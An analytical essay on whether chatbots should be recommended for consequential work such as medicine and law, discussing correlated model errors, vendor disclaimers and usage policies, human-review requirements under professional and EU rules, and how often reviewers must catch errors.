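If a hundred doctors consult the same chatbot, they may all repeat the same mistake. Doctors who rely on their own knowledge may make different mistakes, so a patient who seeks a second opinion may hear the right answer. Recommending a chatbot adds to its users, so a tool that looks like an improvement to each clinic could still leave patients as a whole worse off. Researchers call this problem algorithmic monoculture. *Monoculture Robust Learning* (2026) summarises a 2021 result by Kleinberg and Raghavan, who showed that decision-makers who share a scoring method can do worse overall than independent ones who are individually less consistent.

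Using several vendors may not provide much variety. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared the answers of 71 models to 14,042 multiple-choice questions, each with three wrong options. When two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong option 60% of the time on average, while random choice would have produced 33%. The paper also simulated a job market in which each firm used a randomly chosen model to rank applicants and interviewed the top quarter. With 20 firms, about 20% of applicants got no interviews, compared with about 0.3% if the firms had picked applicants at random. This contrast overstates the harm, because all the firms had the same job description and some applicants were presumably unsuited to it.

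Jo (2026), in *The Subjectivity of Monoculture*, objects that any finding of excessive agreement depends on the analyst's choice of baseline. The 33% figure, for example, rests on the assumption that all wrong options are equally tempting. If one reflects a common misunderstanding, people would tend to agree on it too.

In *The Oracle's Fingerprint*, Spiro (2026) had older models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google forecast the outcomes of 568 questions. The correlation between their errors averaged 0.77, where 0 means no linear relationship and 1 a perfect one. As a rough comparison, the typical figure among human forecasters is 0.1 to 0.3. Spiro found no clear sign that people on a forecasting site had absorbed the models' errors after ChatGPT appeared. This is weak evidence that chatbot users don't absorb them, because the test had only a 23% chance of detecting an effect as small as the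 one he estimated, and skilled forecasters are unlikely to copy a chatbot. The evidence that models share errors is therefore much better than the evidence that their users do. A vendor can also correct a shared error for every user at once, if somebody notices it.

### What a disclaimer proves

Some critics infer from vendors' terms that chatbots are unreliable. *Even AI Companies Know Their Models Can't Be Trusted*, an essay prompted by the Copilot dispute, takes Microsoft's terms to mean that Copilot isn't accurate enough for important tasks. It also points out that those terms require users to cover Microsoft's losses from claims over their use of Copilot. Anthropic's consumer terms for Europe forbid commercial use and cap the company's liability at the greater of £100 or six months' fees. The inference is appealing because vendors know their products best. If they won't stand behind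 the output, a hospital would seem to have little reason to.

But companies sell nearly all software "as is", meaning the buyer accepts it with its faults. Makers of dependable spreadsheets disclaim liability too, since a disclaimer costs little and can help them avoid an expensive lawsuit. A disclaimer is evidence of unreliability only to the extent that unreliable products are more likely than reliable ones to carry it. Suppose that 99% of unreliable products and 95% of reliable ones have a disclaimer. A buyer who initially saw a 50% chance that a product was unreliable should raise that to only about 51% after reading its disclaimer.

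The essay contains evidence against its own inference. It notes that Microsoft's business tools use the same models as the consumer version of Copilot and will therefore have similar faults. But the entertainment clause did not apply to Microsoft 365 Copilot, so whether Microsoft included the clause depended on the product and the customer rather than on the accuracy of the underlying models.

This reply holds for standard legal wording but not for everything vendors write. Spreadsheet licences don't normally include a warning to accountants not to rely on the sums, so Microsoft's instruction about important advice is somewhat more informative than an "as is" clause. Microsoft's admission that Copilot's answers may misrepresent the pages they draw on is better evidence, because it describes a specific failure that a company would have no reason to mention if its product didn't have it.

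Buyers would learn more from contracts if the terms varied with the task. A vendor might offer a warranty that its chatbot will copy figures correctly from invoices but refuse one for drug doses. The warranty would be a sign of real confidence, because the vendor would be risking its own money. The refusal would be harder to interpret, because one wrong dose can cost more than a thousand wrong invoices. Buyers would learn most by comparing warranties for tasks with similar potential losses, such as two kinds of tax question, or what an insurer charges for the same cover on each.

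### What a much better model would change

Marcus said in GZERO Media's *Is it possible to create artificial intelligence that doesn't lie?* (2023) that GPT-5 and GPT-6 would still hallucinate if they were just bigger models trained on more data. His prediction didn't address how often errors occur, which a deployer also needs to know.

The argument about errors with no visible sign depends heavily on how often they occur. A misprint in a drug reference book has no visible sign either, and hospitals accept that risk because misprints are rare. But a higher average score might not make chatbots comparable to reference books. *AI's Reliability Gap* describes research by Rabanser and colleagues (2026), who found that reliability lags well behind accuracy and in some respects doesn't improve at all as models advance.

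In *Generative AI is untrustworthy*, the philosopher Duncan Pritchard (2026) argues that a low error rate is not enough to make a source trustworthy. The source must also be safe, meaning that it could not easily have been wrong. He imagines a parachute that opens 99% of the time but, because of a design flaw, nearly fails on every jump. He considers generative AI similar because it can easily produce falsehoods even though most of its output is accurate. The example is persuasive largely because a 1% failure rate is appalling for a parachute. If the parachute failed once in a billion jumps, most people would probably accept the flaw. Pritchard also allows that users can gain knowledge from AI if they have independent support for the answer, so he objects to relying on AI alone.

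The argument about checking holds as long as professionals have to check everything. A lawyer who must read every cited case spends the same time whether one in ten is false or one in ten thousand. Yuvaraj expects verification to become more important as people trust AI more, because mistakes will harm clients more. But professions can change their rules. Auditors already examine samples of transactions, and regulators might allow similar sampling for a tool whose errors were rare enough.

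Greater accuracy wouldn't give the person who signs a document the reasons she lacks. Still, a doctor can rely on a blood analyser without being able to explain its chemistry, because she can point to tests of how well it analyses blood. ECRI notes that general chatbots haven't been validated in this way for health care. Validation for a particular task would largely answer the objection about responsibility, but a better model won't necessarily have been validated.

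Monoculture might get worse in one respect as models improve. Kim and colleagues found that more accurate models had more highly correlated errors, even when they came from different companies. Better models would make fewer mistakes, but they might share more of the ones that remained.

Bender also thinks that even a chatbot that reliably gave the right answer would be a terrible way to find information, because people who receive a single answer stop comparing sources and don't learn which ones to trust. That could be a real loss for a patient who will have to manage an illness for years, but it matters much less to a nurse who needs the correct dose within a minute.

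## The case for recommending chatbots for consequential work

Supporters of chatbots accept that some answers are wrong and that users can't always tell which. But they argue that critics wrongly compare chatbots with a source that never errs. People who need help rarely have such a source, and their alternative may be a rushed professional, a web search or nothing.

People who recommend chatbots for consequential work make two claims that need different evidence. The modest claim is that people should use chatbots as one input among several. The strong claim is that on some tasks the chatbot should act without a human reviewer, because the reviewer makes the results worse. OpenAI and Anthropic defend only the modest claim when they promote their health and legal products.

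### The best available human

In *The Best Available Human Standard* (2023), Ethan Mollick, who teaches entrepreneurship, proposed asking whether the best AI available at a given time and place would do a better job than the best human actually available. For example, an experienced co-founder would give better business advice than a chatbot, but many people with an idea for a company don't know one.

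Mollick wrote that for many people the best available human "is nobody". He had education, health care and mental health in mind, but did not recommend chatbots for them because he thought the AI of 2023 couldn't yet handle any of them well or safely. He wanted experts to test the tools quickly, since people were already using them without guidance. Models have improved greatly since then, so his verdict is out of date. But anyone who applies his standard still has to show that the AI does better at the task than the best available human.

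The argument is strong in law, where low-income Americans got no help or inadequate help with 92% of the civil legal problems that substantially affected them, according to a study cited in LawNext's *Claude for Legal and Access to Justice* (2026). Anthropic's *Claude for the legal industry* (2026) argues that legal services are out of reach for many people and small businesses. The company now lets users connect Claude to databases of real court decisions, which should reduce how often it invents cases. Anthropic has a commercial interest here, since legal professionals are the most engaged users of Cowork, its tool for office work. Bob Ambrogi, the lawyer who writes LawNext, finds the project promising but points out that nobody yet has data on whether people without lawyers do better in court with such tools.

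OpenAI makes a similar case for Health in ChatGPT, which lets American users connect their medical records to the chatbot. When the company made it widely available in July 2026, its vice-president for health products, Ashley Alexander, said that not everyone has access to good or timely care, according to Fierce Healthcare's *OpenAI makes Health in ChatGPT widely available, moving deeper into consumer health*. OpenAI's *AI as a Healthcare Ally* (2026) reports that seven in ten health conversations take place outside normal clinic hours. This is weaker evidence of unmet need than it seems, because a clinic that opens for 40 hours a week is closed for 76% of the week, and questions spread evenly over the week would produce a similar figure. Still, someone who asks at midnight usually can't reach her doctor then.

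A chatbot isn't always better than having nobody to ask. A man in Florida is suing OpenAI over advice that he says delayed his treatment for a life-threatening blood clot in the lung. If he is right, he might have been better off with no answer, because a frightened person with nobody to ask may go to hospital. Asked about the lawsuit, Alexander said that treating chatbots as the sole explanation for medical decisions is an oversimplification and could keep people from the benefits. Ambrogi sees a similar danger in law, where someone who gets a confident answer from a chatbot may never reach the volunteer lawyer at the courthouse. A fair comparison has to include what people would do without the chatbot, as well as whom they could ask.

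Mollick's standard also gives less support to employers than to individuals. The best available human in a law firm is a lawyer, and in a hospital it is usually a doctor. An employer who recommends a chatbot to these professionals has to show that they work better with it than without it.

### The harm of doing without

A hospital that bans chatbots may also harm patients, but the harm is harder to see. When a chatbot gives dangerous advice, there is a transcript and an injured person who can complain. When a doctor misses a diagnosis that a chatbot would have suggested, the patient may never learn that the tool could have helped.

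The potential benefit is large. The cardiologist Topol (2026) cites an estimate by Johns Hopkins researchers that diagnostic errors permanently disable or kill nearly 800,000 Americans a year. That estimate covers all the harm from diagnostic errors, not just the part that chatbots would prevent. A chatbot would prevent harm only if it suggested the right diagnosis in a case that doctors get wrong and the doctors accepted it. It would also lead doctors into some new errors.

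OpenAI's *Keeping Patients First* (2026) describes a study of more than 155,000 adults who were eligible for a drug that prevents HIV infection. Those who used a chatbot built on OpenAI's technology were three times as likely to start the drug as those who didn't. People who chose to use the chatbot may already have been more interested in the drug, so the chatbot probably didn't cause the whole difference. It gave standardised information and reminders, which is much safer than answering any medical question a patient types.

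### What the warnings leave open

The vendors' warnings against sole reliance are compatible with the modest claim, since they allow people to use a chatbot alongside other sources. OpenAI's *Launching Health in ChatGPT* (2026) describes the product as "supporting, not replacing" professional care and encourages people to verify important information. A clinic that recommends it for preparing questions before an appointment is following OpenAI's advice, but letting it make the diagnosis would go against the earlier *Introducing ChatGPT Health*, which said the product was not intended for diagnosis or treatment.

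The warnings fit less well with the argument about access. OpenAI advises people to discuss medical decisions with their healthcare provider, but the argument is strongest for people who can't reach one. They have to wait for care or rely on the chatbot alone. A vendor that justifies its product to them by citing the shortage of doctors can't also count on a doctor to catch the product's mistakes.

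But she may have other ways to check. A patient can read a medicine's leaflet, and a tenant can look up the housing law a chatbot cites. Such checks work best for simple facts. Ambrogi notes that people without lawyers may be unable to judge whether a real court decision supports their argument, or whether their court allows the procedure a chatbot suggests.

Organisations with trained staff can follow vendors' warnings more easily. According to OpenAI, employees who telephone discharged patients at AdventHealth, an American hospital group, used to spend 10 to 20 minutes documenting each call. With ChatGPT drafting the notes and employees reviewing them, this fell to about five minutes, and each employee could make 12 to 14 calls a day instead of about eight. OpenAI says quality did not suffer but gives no error rates before or after the change.

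### Vendors' reliance on their own models

Vendors also use chatbots for their own important work. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* (2026) reports that by May 2026, Claude had written more than 80% of the code added to the company's codebase. If a company trusts its model with the software its business runs on, others might reasonably trust it with important work too.

Anthropic's own use of Claude is better evidence than an advertisement, because Anthropic suffers when its software fails. But Anthropic doesn't rely on Claude alone. Engineers direct the work and review the code, and an automated reviewer, also based on Claude, reads every proposed change. Anthropic tested this reviewer on old code and found that it would have caught about a third of the bugs behind past incidents on its chatbot's website. People still have so much to check that human review has become a bottleneck. Anthropic's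 practice therefore supports only the modest claim that a model is worth using with checks.

Code is also unusually easy to check. A programmer can run it, test it automatically and often undo a change that causes trouble. Legal advice can't be tested this way, and a tenant may not learn that hers was bad until she loses in court. Software tests miss some faults, especially security flaws, but they find many before anyone is harmed. Anthropic's experience is therefore most relevant to tasks with a quick, objective test, such as writing a spreadsheet formula that must reproduce known totals.

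Anthropic reports that its staff have had to correct Claude less and less over the past year, even on problems with no clear specification. On the most open-ended tasks, Claude succeeded without correction in 76% of sessions in May 2026, up 50 percentage points in six months. Another copy of Claude judged the results, so the figure needs independent confirmation. Even if it is right, it is more useful to an engineer than to a layperson, because an engineer is more likely to notice when a session has failed. Mollick similarly wrote of a newer Google model in November 2025, in a passage quoted by Willison, that it "still needs a manager who can guide and check it".

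### When a reviewer makes results worse

*Will Autonomous AI Exceed AI-Aided Physicians as the Best Medical Care?* (2026), by the bioethicist Ezekiel Emanuel and three co-authors, argues that AI already rivals or outperforms doctors at gathering information, listing possible diagnoses, choosing tests, prescribing treatment that follows guidelines and managing chronic disease. It also argues that once AI alone is consistently better than doctors alone, a doctor who corrects it will probably make care worse. The paper predicts that autonomous AI will be ready for "some, maybe many" workflows by 2030, so its case is largely a forecast rather than advice to remove reviewers now.

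A reviewer can do harm because she may replace correct answers with wrong ones. Suppose a system makes errors in a share *e* of cases. The reviewer catches and corrects a share *c* of those errors (her catch rate) but wrongly changes a share *w* of the correct answers. Review reduces the number of errors only if

*e* × *c* > (1 − *e*) × *w*.

Suppose a reviewer catches half of a system's errors. If the system is wrong 10% of the time, her review helps as long as she changes fewer than about 5.6% of its correct answers to wrong ones. If it is wrong 0.1% of the time, her review helps only if she does this to fewer than about one correct answer in 2,000. In Southwick's *Ezekiel Emanuel* (2026), Emanuel said that doctors correcting an AI that is right 99.9% of the time can introduce errors.

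Current systems are much less accurate than that on hard cases. In one study that Emanuel and his colleagues cite, an OpenAI model ranked the correct diagnosis first in 60% of complex cases, far more often than the doctors in the comparison. Those doctors would probably catch few of the model's errors, but even if they caught only 10%, their review would help as long as they changed fewer than about 7% of its correct answers to wrong ones.

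A 2024 meta-analysis of 106 experiments, described in Medical Economics' *When will human physicians start dragging down AI in health care?* (2026), found that combining humans and AI improved results when humans alone did better than AI. When AI alone did better, adding a human made results significantly worse. A 2025 review of 52 clinical studies found that teams of doctors and AI did not outperform medical AI alone. This suggests that human review adds nothing, which is a weaker finding than that it does harm.

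One proposed cause is algorithm aversion, people's tendency to override an algorithm even after learning it is more accurate than they are. It is strongest among highly trained experts. Doctors may also lose skill as they leave more of the work to AI. But the results could depend on who does the reviewing. BMJ Future Health (2026) discusses studies that also contradict the idea that a human and a computer do better together, and notes that many participants had never used advanced generative AI. Training might help them work with it better.

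Chess provides some support for the strong claim, though the dates also count against it. An unaided human last beat an unaided computer in 2005, and by 2017 computers alone had surpassed the best teams of humans and computers. This suggests that for some years after computers overtook humans, the best teams were still better than computers alone. Medicine could go through a similar period, in which removing the doctor too early would make care worse.

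Pranav Rajpurkar and Topol suggested a different solution in a *New York Times* essay in February 2025. They warned that AI seemed to be outperforming doctors even when the doctors used it as a tool (quoted in Guts and Growth's *The Future of Medicine*, 2025). According to Gilbert + Tobin's *How typos can change your AI medical diagnosis*, they proposed three ways of dividing the work. In one, the doctor begins by interviewing and examining the patient. A clear division could avoid some of the harm from needless corrections while leaving the doctor with work that a chatbot can't do.

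### Whether the evidence carries over to patients

Most of the evidence for the strong claim comes from simulated cases. Southwick reports that Topol, despite his earlier warning about doctors who use AI, said the claim "remains unproven" for this reason. The physician Sumant Ranji adds in *Insights from Sumant Ranji, MD* (2026) that doing better at steps such as diagnosis doesn't necessarily improve patients' health. In a randomised trial in Kenyan clinics, an AI assistant improved the documentation of diagnoses and treatment plans but did not affect how often treatment failed. The clinicians remained in charge, so the trial didn't test AI acting alone.

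Emanuel agrees that AI needs more testing in real clinics, and he blames the shortage of studies on unsettled rules about regulation, liability and payment. That is a fair explanation for systems that would treat patients unsupervised. But researchers could record a system's advice without acting on it and later compare it with what turned out to be wrong with the patient. This would safely test the system's diagnoses, though not the effect of the treatment it recommends.

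Some of the strong claim's supporters would profit if others accepted it. Vinod Khosla, one of Emanuel's co-authors, has investments in OpenAI and in Curai Health, a virtual clinic run by his son Neal, who is also a co-author. Doctors have an interest too, since they could lose work and authority. eMarketer's *Doctors and AI advocates clash over who should make clinical decisions* describes a survey in which none of the physicians wanted AI to manage routine clinical decisions without a physician's oversight. But the division isn't only about money. In Kolata's *A.I. Is Making Doctors Answer a Question*, a doctor who has not worked with AI companies said he and many colleagues were having to ask when to "get out of the way".

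### Good averages and rare severe errors

The inequality above counts every error equally, but some errors matter far more than others. A reviewer might prevent one death but order ten unnecessary blood tests, which would increase the total number of errors, yet most patients would want her to stay. Emanuel and his colleagues concede that doctors still match or outperform AI in some studies, including on cases with atypical features. If mistakes are also most dangerous in these cases, a system that performs better on average could still do more harm.

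Averages can also hide differences between users. According to Gilbert + Tobin, MIT researchers found that typos, tone and stray spaces in a message can significantly reduce AI's clinical accuracy. People who write in a hurry or in a second language might therefore get worse advice than the test results suggest, and some of them have the least access to a doctor.

A chatbot with a low error rate still makes many errors when enough people use it. Alexander said that OpenAI's latest models correctly sent people to emergency care more than 99% of the time in the company's evaluations. More than 300 million people ask ChatGPT about health each week. If one in 1,000 of them described an emergency and the chatbot missed 1% of those, it would correctly send 297,000 people a week to hospital and fail to send 3,000. Whether people are safer with it depends on how many of the 297,000 would have stayed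 at home without it, and how many of the 3,000 would have gone to hospital.

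## The middle position: use them, with a person checking

Most vendors, regulators and professional bodies allow people to use chatbots for consequential work if a competent person reviews the output and takes responsibility for the result. The rules differ on who the reviewer must be, what they must review and whether they can overrule the chatbot.

### What the vendors require

Anthropic's *Usage Policy*, in the version that took effect on 12 November 2026, contains the stricter of the two main vendor rules. The rule covers what Anthropic calls high-risk recommendations, meaning advice to an individual or decisions about one in any of 11 areas, including law, medicine, personal finance, credit, housing, employment and public benefits. A qualified person must "meaningfully review" the recommendation before it reaches someone who might rely on it, or before anyone acts on the decision. The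 reviewer needs enough training or experience to evaluate output in that field, a licence if the law requires one for the activity, and the authority to change the recommendation. The reviewer also remains responsible for its accuracy. The person affected must be told that AI helped produce the recommendation.

The rule covers less work than the list suggests. It does not apply when Claude explains what a law says without applying it to anyone's circumstances, or when it does internal research and summaries that aren't themselves the recommendation. If Claude summarised fifty documents for a solicitor, the rule would not require her to review the summary. She would still have to review her final advice, but that review might not show her that the summary had left out an important letter.

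Anthropic also waives review for some decisions that are wholly in the person's favour, such as granting a benefit or paying an insurance claim, but not for partial payments. The exception makes sense if the aim is to protect individuals, because wrongly refusing a claim may leave a patient without treatment, while the insurer bears the loss if a claim is paid by mistake. Anthropic evidently doesn't think that review makes every use acceptable, since it bans the use of Claude to make or suggest decisions about whom to arrest, charge or sentence, even if a person reviews them.

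Anthropic introduced the rule in May 2024 and has changed it twice since. Its *Updating our usage policy* explained that some decisions have significant consequences for individuals and require specialised expertise. In 2025, *Usage policy update* narrowed the rule to output that consumers see, which left out dealings between businesses. The current version has no such limit and expressly covers screening and ranking job candidates. Companies may have missed this change because most headlines were about a new ban on cruelty towards Claude, according to Marks & Clerk's *Be Nice To Claude* (2026). The law firm also warns that a company with a customer-facing chatbot built on Claude may be exposed to its own users' behaviour.

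OpenAI has narrowed one of its rules. From October 2025 its policy barred "provision of tailored advice that requires a license" without appropriate involvement by a licensed professional. ChatGPT continued to answer medical and legal questions, as Tom's Guide's *ChatGPT will still offer medical and legal advice* explained, although many users thought the rule would stop it. OpenAI's *Usage policies* (2026), in force since 20 November, apply the restriction to people who build or offer AI tools that give such advice to others. The rule now covers a start-up that sells an unsupervised lease adviser, but no longer covers a tenant who asks ChatGPT about her own lease.

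OpenAI separately prohibits automating high-stakes actions in sensitive areas "without human review". It lists 12 such areas, most of which are also on Anthropic's list, and the rule covers transactions and submissions as well as decisions. Letting an agent file a court document without review would presumably break it. But OpenAI does not explain what a review involves, who is competent to do it or whether the reviewer must be able to change the result. "Appropriate involvement" by a professional is similarly vague. It could mean that a lawyer reads every answer, or that she approves the tool once before it goes on sale.

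These rules complicate the argument that chatbots help people who can't get a professional. If a charity wants Claude to advise tenants on individual disputes, Anthropic requires a qualified person to review each answer before the tenant receives it. The charity probably wanted a chatbot because it had too few qualified people. The charity can still offer general information about housing law, which is useful but leaves the tenant to work out how the law applies to her. Anthropic lists no exception for a tenant who asks Claude directly, although its wording about delivering advice suggests that the rules are mainly meant for people who advise others.

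Vendors will also find it hard to enforce a duty to review. Anthropic monitors how people use Claude and can suspend those who break its policy. But a doctor reads a draft outside the chat, so Anthropic generally can't see whether she read it carefully, or at all.

### What lawyers must verify

In Formal Opinion 512, issued in July 2024, the American Bar Association (ABA) advised that lawyers who use generative AI should review its output themselves. They can't leave legal advice or other work that needs their professional judgment to the tool alone. They have full power to overrule it, since they answer for the work to the client and the court. JD Supra's *ABA Weighs in on Generative AI Use in Legal Practice* notes that ABA opinions are persuasive but do not bind state bars or courts.

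The amount of checking the opinion requires depends on the tool and the task. A tool designed for legal work "may require less independent verification or review", particularly if the lawyer's earlier experience gives her a reasonable basis for relying on it. Mississippi's bar copied this passage word for word. A commentator in the National Law Review calls the guidance wrong.

The passage is sensible for some tasks. A lawyer who asks for ten possible arguments loses little if three are useless. For citations, however, experience can be a poor guide. A lawyer who finds the first thirty correct has learned something about the tool, but if she then stops checking, she will seldom discover later errors, so her apparent record of success will keep growing. Charlotin's database includes errors from products made specifically for lawyers, so their output needs checking too.

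### What European law requires

The EU's AI Act puts the main duty on the provider, the company that develops an AI system or puts it on the market under its own name. This duty applies to "high-risk" systems, such as those for selecting job applicants or assessing credit, rather than to every chatbot. The provider must design the system so that people can oversee it effectively while it is in use. The European Commission's *Article 14* requires that the people assigned to oversee the system be able to understand its limits, interpret its output correctly, disregard, override or reverse that output in any particular situation, and stop the system safely.

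The strictest check applies to systems that identify people remotely from biometric data such as their faces. Two competent people must separately confirm an identification before the deployer acts on it, although the law allows exceptions for police and border control.

Article 14 also requires providers to enable overseers to "remain aware" of automation bias, the tendency to accept an automated system's output and discount evidence against it. Laux and Ruschemeier (2025), in *Automation Bias in the AI Act*, argue that this focus on providers does not adequately address two causes of the bias, the system's design and the context in which people use it. The context is largely the deployer's responsibility. For example, a provider can explain automation bias in a training video, but the employer decides whether a reviewer gets ten cases a day or two hundred. Laux and Ruschemeier also think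 the awareness requirement will be hard to enforce. This is plausible, since a reviewer who knows about the bias can still approve a false answer.

The EU has postponed the duties for high-risk systems, and Article 14 will now take effect on 2 December 2027 for uses such as recruitment and on 2 August 2028 for AI in products that EU safety law covers, according to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 14*.

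The EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), in force since 2018, already restricts decisions "based solely on automated processing" that have legal or similarly significant effects on a person. An organisation can make such decisions only in limited circumstances, for example with the person's explicit consent. Someone who has consented can then give their own view, contest the decision and ask for a person at the organisation to intervene. Review under these rules happens after the decision and on request, whereas Anthropic usually requires it beforehand.

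If a person takes part in the decision from the start, the restriction may not apply, which gives organisations a reason to add a nominal reviewer. European privacy regulators have tried to prevent this with guidance that human involvement counts only if it is more than a token gesture and the reviewer has the authority and competence to change the decision.

### The manager with two hundred rejections

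These rules apply differently to a manager who approves a chatbot's rejections of two hundred job applicants in an afternoon, with one click each. She would very probably break Anthropic's rule, because a review that lasts a few seconds is hard to call meaningful. She might comply with OpenAI's policy, since a human did review the decisions in some sense. Privacy regulators would probably treat the decisions as solely automated, based on their guidance.

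Article 14 of the AI Act would require the provider to build a system that let the manager reverse each rejection, but the system might comply even if she never reversed one. A separate article requires deployers to choose overseers with the necessary competence, training and authority. This would exclude an unqualified manager, but it wouldn't necessarily stop a qualified one from working too fast.

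### Why a reviewer is supposed to help

The main reason to require review is that an unreliable source can be part of a reliable process. Newspapers print stories from unreliable informants after confirming them elsewhere, and law firms use drafts by trainees who often get the law wrong. Similarly, a chatbot that invents one citation in ten could still be useful to a lawyer who looks up every citation and deletes the false ones.

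The other purpose is to keep a person responsible for the work. Clients can sue their lawyer, complain to the bar or ask her to explain her advice. The lawyer knows this, so she has a motive to check it. If she uses a chatbot and signs the result, her clients keep these protections. This partly answers Bender's objection that nobody can hold a chatbot accountable.

A rule can achieve one of these purposes without the other. The client can still sue a reviewer who misses every error, and an anonymous checker might catch most errors without being held responsible for the rest. The two main objections to the middle position are about reviewers who are responsible for errors they can't realistically catch.

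### Whether the requirement makes bad tools acceptable

*The flaws of policies requiring human oversight of government algorithms* (Green, 2021) examined 41 laws, legislative proposals and guidance documents. Canada, for example, required a human to make the final decision when federal agencies used high-risk AI. Green found that policymakers justified such rules by appealing to human rights and dignity but rarely cited evidence that oversight protected them. When policymakers did cite research on how people work with algorithms, they usually raised concerns, particularly that people rely on algorithms too much. Green concluded that the vast majority of the research suggests people can't reliably do what the policies ask.

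If he is right, the requirement may even make things worse. An agency that could never persuade the public to let an inaccurate algorithm decide who gets benefits may be able to introduce it by promising that an official will check each decision. The official can't correct the errors, but the promise reduces scrutiny of the tool. Green calls this "a false sense of security". A practitioner quoted in IAPP's *EU AI Act shines light on human oversight needs* similarly complains that too many people see human oversight "as a panacea" and stop worrying about the AI once somebody is looking at it.

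Green would let governments use algorithms with human review, but he proposes that an agency first justify in writing why an algorithm is suitable for the decision, with evidence that the planned form of oversight works. The public would then review the justification, and the agency could use the algorithm only after approval. If the algorithm is untrustworthy or violates fundamental rights, the agency shouldn't use it even with a reviewer.

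One reply is that Green wrote before ChatGPT existed, and many of his examples are tools that predict what a person will do. A judge can't check a score for a defendant's risk of reoffending before she makes her decision, but she can look up a case that a chatbot cites. People who are bad at correcting risk scores might therefore be much better at correcting chatbots. This argument is convincing for citations and sums, but not for a ranking of job applicants, which is also a prediction.

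Defenders of the AI Act can also reply that it doesn't rely on human review alone. Article 14 presents oversight as a way to reduce risks, particularly those that persist despite the Act's other requirements for high-risk systems. Green's criticism applies better to the vendors. Anthropic and OpenAI require review of high-stakes output, but their usage policies don't require deployers to show that the chatbot is accurate enough for the task or that their reviewers can find its mistakes.

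Green's concern is serious if a government agency would not buy the algorithm without the review requirement. In many offices, however, employees already use chatbots without permission, so dropping the requirement would leave more of the output unchecked. Green's proposal is still useful there, because a company can demand evidence that review works even without a public vote.

### Whether the reviewer just takes the blame

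Madeleine Elish, an anthropologist, is more concerned about what happens to the reviewer. She coined the term "moral crumple zone" for someone who takes the blame when an automated system fails, despite having little control over it. A car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a crash to protect the people inside. Elish argues that blaming the nearest human operator can similarly protect the technology and the company behind it.

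The manager with two hundred rejections is in roughly this position. She didn't choose the chatbot or the number of applications, and she may not be able to see why it rejected anyone, but her name is on every decision. If an applicant proves discrimination, the employer can say that a trained manager approved the rejection, and the vendor can say that its policy required her to review the chatbot's decision. Green makes the related argument that oversight policies let vendors and agencies pass accountability down to "lower-level human operators".

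Vendors benefit from this arrangement. OpenAI, Google and Anthropic protect themselves from claims partly through rules about legal advice that shift liability to users, according to Bloomberg Government's *ChatGPT Terms Act as Liability Shield for Doling Out Legal Advice*. Brenda Leong, a lawyer quoted there, thinks users bear some responsibility for understanding that the machine is "definitely not your lawyer". That seems fair to a user who can get advice elsewhere, but less fair to an employee whose manager told her to use the tool.

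Reviewers differ greatly in how much control they have, and this is the best reply to Elish. A barrister can refuse to use a chatbot, read every case it suggests and take another day if she needs one. If she submits an invented case anyway, it is reasonable to blame her. The threat of blame may also make her more careful. Anthropic's policy gives some protection to reviewers with less control, because it requires them to be qualified and to have the authority to change the output.

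But formal authority is of little use to a reviewer without the time to exercise it, and neither vendor's policy specifies how much time she must have. She also needs to be able to reject output without annoying her employer, and Appian's survey suggests this isn't possible everywhere. Holding her responsible can motivate her to look harder, but it won't help her find an error she has no practical way to detect.

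### How many errors the reviewer has to catch

The middle position therefore depends on a factual assumption, that reviewers catch enough errors under the conditions in which they actually work. How many is enough depends on how often the chatbot is wrong. With *e* again standing for the chatbot's error rate and *c* for the reviewer's catch rate, the residual error, meaning the share of cases that are still wrong after review, is

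*e* × (1 − *c*).

This leaves out correct answers that she wrongly changes. If an organisation can tolerate errors in at most a share *r* of cases, its reviewers need a catch rate of at least

*c* = 1 − *r*/*e*.

Suppose a chatbot is wrong in 10% of cases and lawyers working without it are wrong in 3%. A lawyer who reviews its output has to catch 70% of its errors to do as well as she would without it. If she catches only 30%, the result will still be wrong in 7% of cases, which is better than the chatbot alone but worse than if she had done the work herself. If the chatbot were wrong in 4% of cases, she would need to catch only 25% of its errors.

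Like the earlier inequality, the formula gives trivial and serious errors the same weight. The catch rate may also fall as the chatbot improves, either because the reviewer checks less, as Bender warned, or because the remaining errors are harder to spot.

None of these vendor, professional or European rules on human review requires reviewers to catch a minimum share of errors. An organisation can appoint qualified reviewers, give them authority to overrule the chatbot and still not know whether they catch nine errors in ten or one in ten.

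## How often chatbots are wrong, and whether the errors can be foreseen

The share of errors that reviewers need to catch depends on how often the chatbot is wrong. Published error rates are only a rough guide, because they vary with the task, the model and what the researchers count as an error. Deployers also need to know whether anyone can predict where the errors will occur, which even a precise error rate for their task would not show.

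Suppose two chatbots each copy the totals from 1,000 invoices and get 950 right. The first gets only the 50 handwritten invoices wrong, while the second makes its 50 errors at random. An employer could safely use the first by giving the handwritten invoices to a clerk, but someone would have to check all 1,000 of the second's totals.

### What an accuracy figure leaves out

Average accuracy is the share of answers or tasks that a chatbot gets right. Most benchmarks, the standard sets of questions or tasks that researchers use to compare models, report little else. *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* (Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) argues that average accuracy isn't enough to judge agents by, and proposes further measures based on how engineers assess aircraft and nuclear reactors.

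Consistency is the extent to which the same request produces the same result. Rabanser and colleagues imagine an airline's AI agent that, given the same customer and the same policy, approves a refund on three of five attempts and refuses it on the other two. The airline would be treating identical customers differently. But a consistent agent isn't necessarily accurate, since it could wrongly refuse the refund every time.

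Calibration is the match between a chatbot's stated confidence and how often it is right. If a well-calibrated chatbot is 90% confident in each of 100 answers, about 90 of them will be right. But a chatbot that is right 70% of the time and reports 70% confidence in every answer is perfectly calibrated, and its confidence can't help a reviewer decide which answers to check. That requires discrimination, which means that the chatbot is more confident when it is right than when it is wrong.

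Severity is how much harm an error does, which an accuracy score doesn't measure. Rabanser and colleagues compare two imaginary agents that manage files, both with 80% accuracy. One sometimes puts a document in the wrong folder, which takes seconds to fix, and the other sometimes deletes documents permanently.

### Error rates in news and law

The BBC and the European Broadcasting Union (EBU), an association of public broadcasters, ran one of the largest tests of chatbots' everyday factual answers. For the EBU's *News Integrity in AI Assistants* (2025), journalists from 22 broadcasters in 18 countries judged about 3,000 answers that ChatGPT, Copilot, Gemini and Perplexity (a chatbot built around web search) gave to questions about the news.

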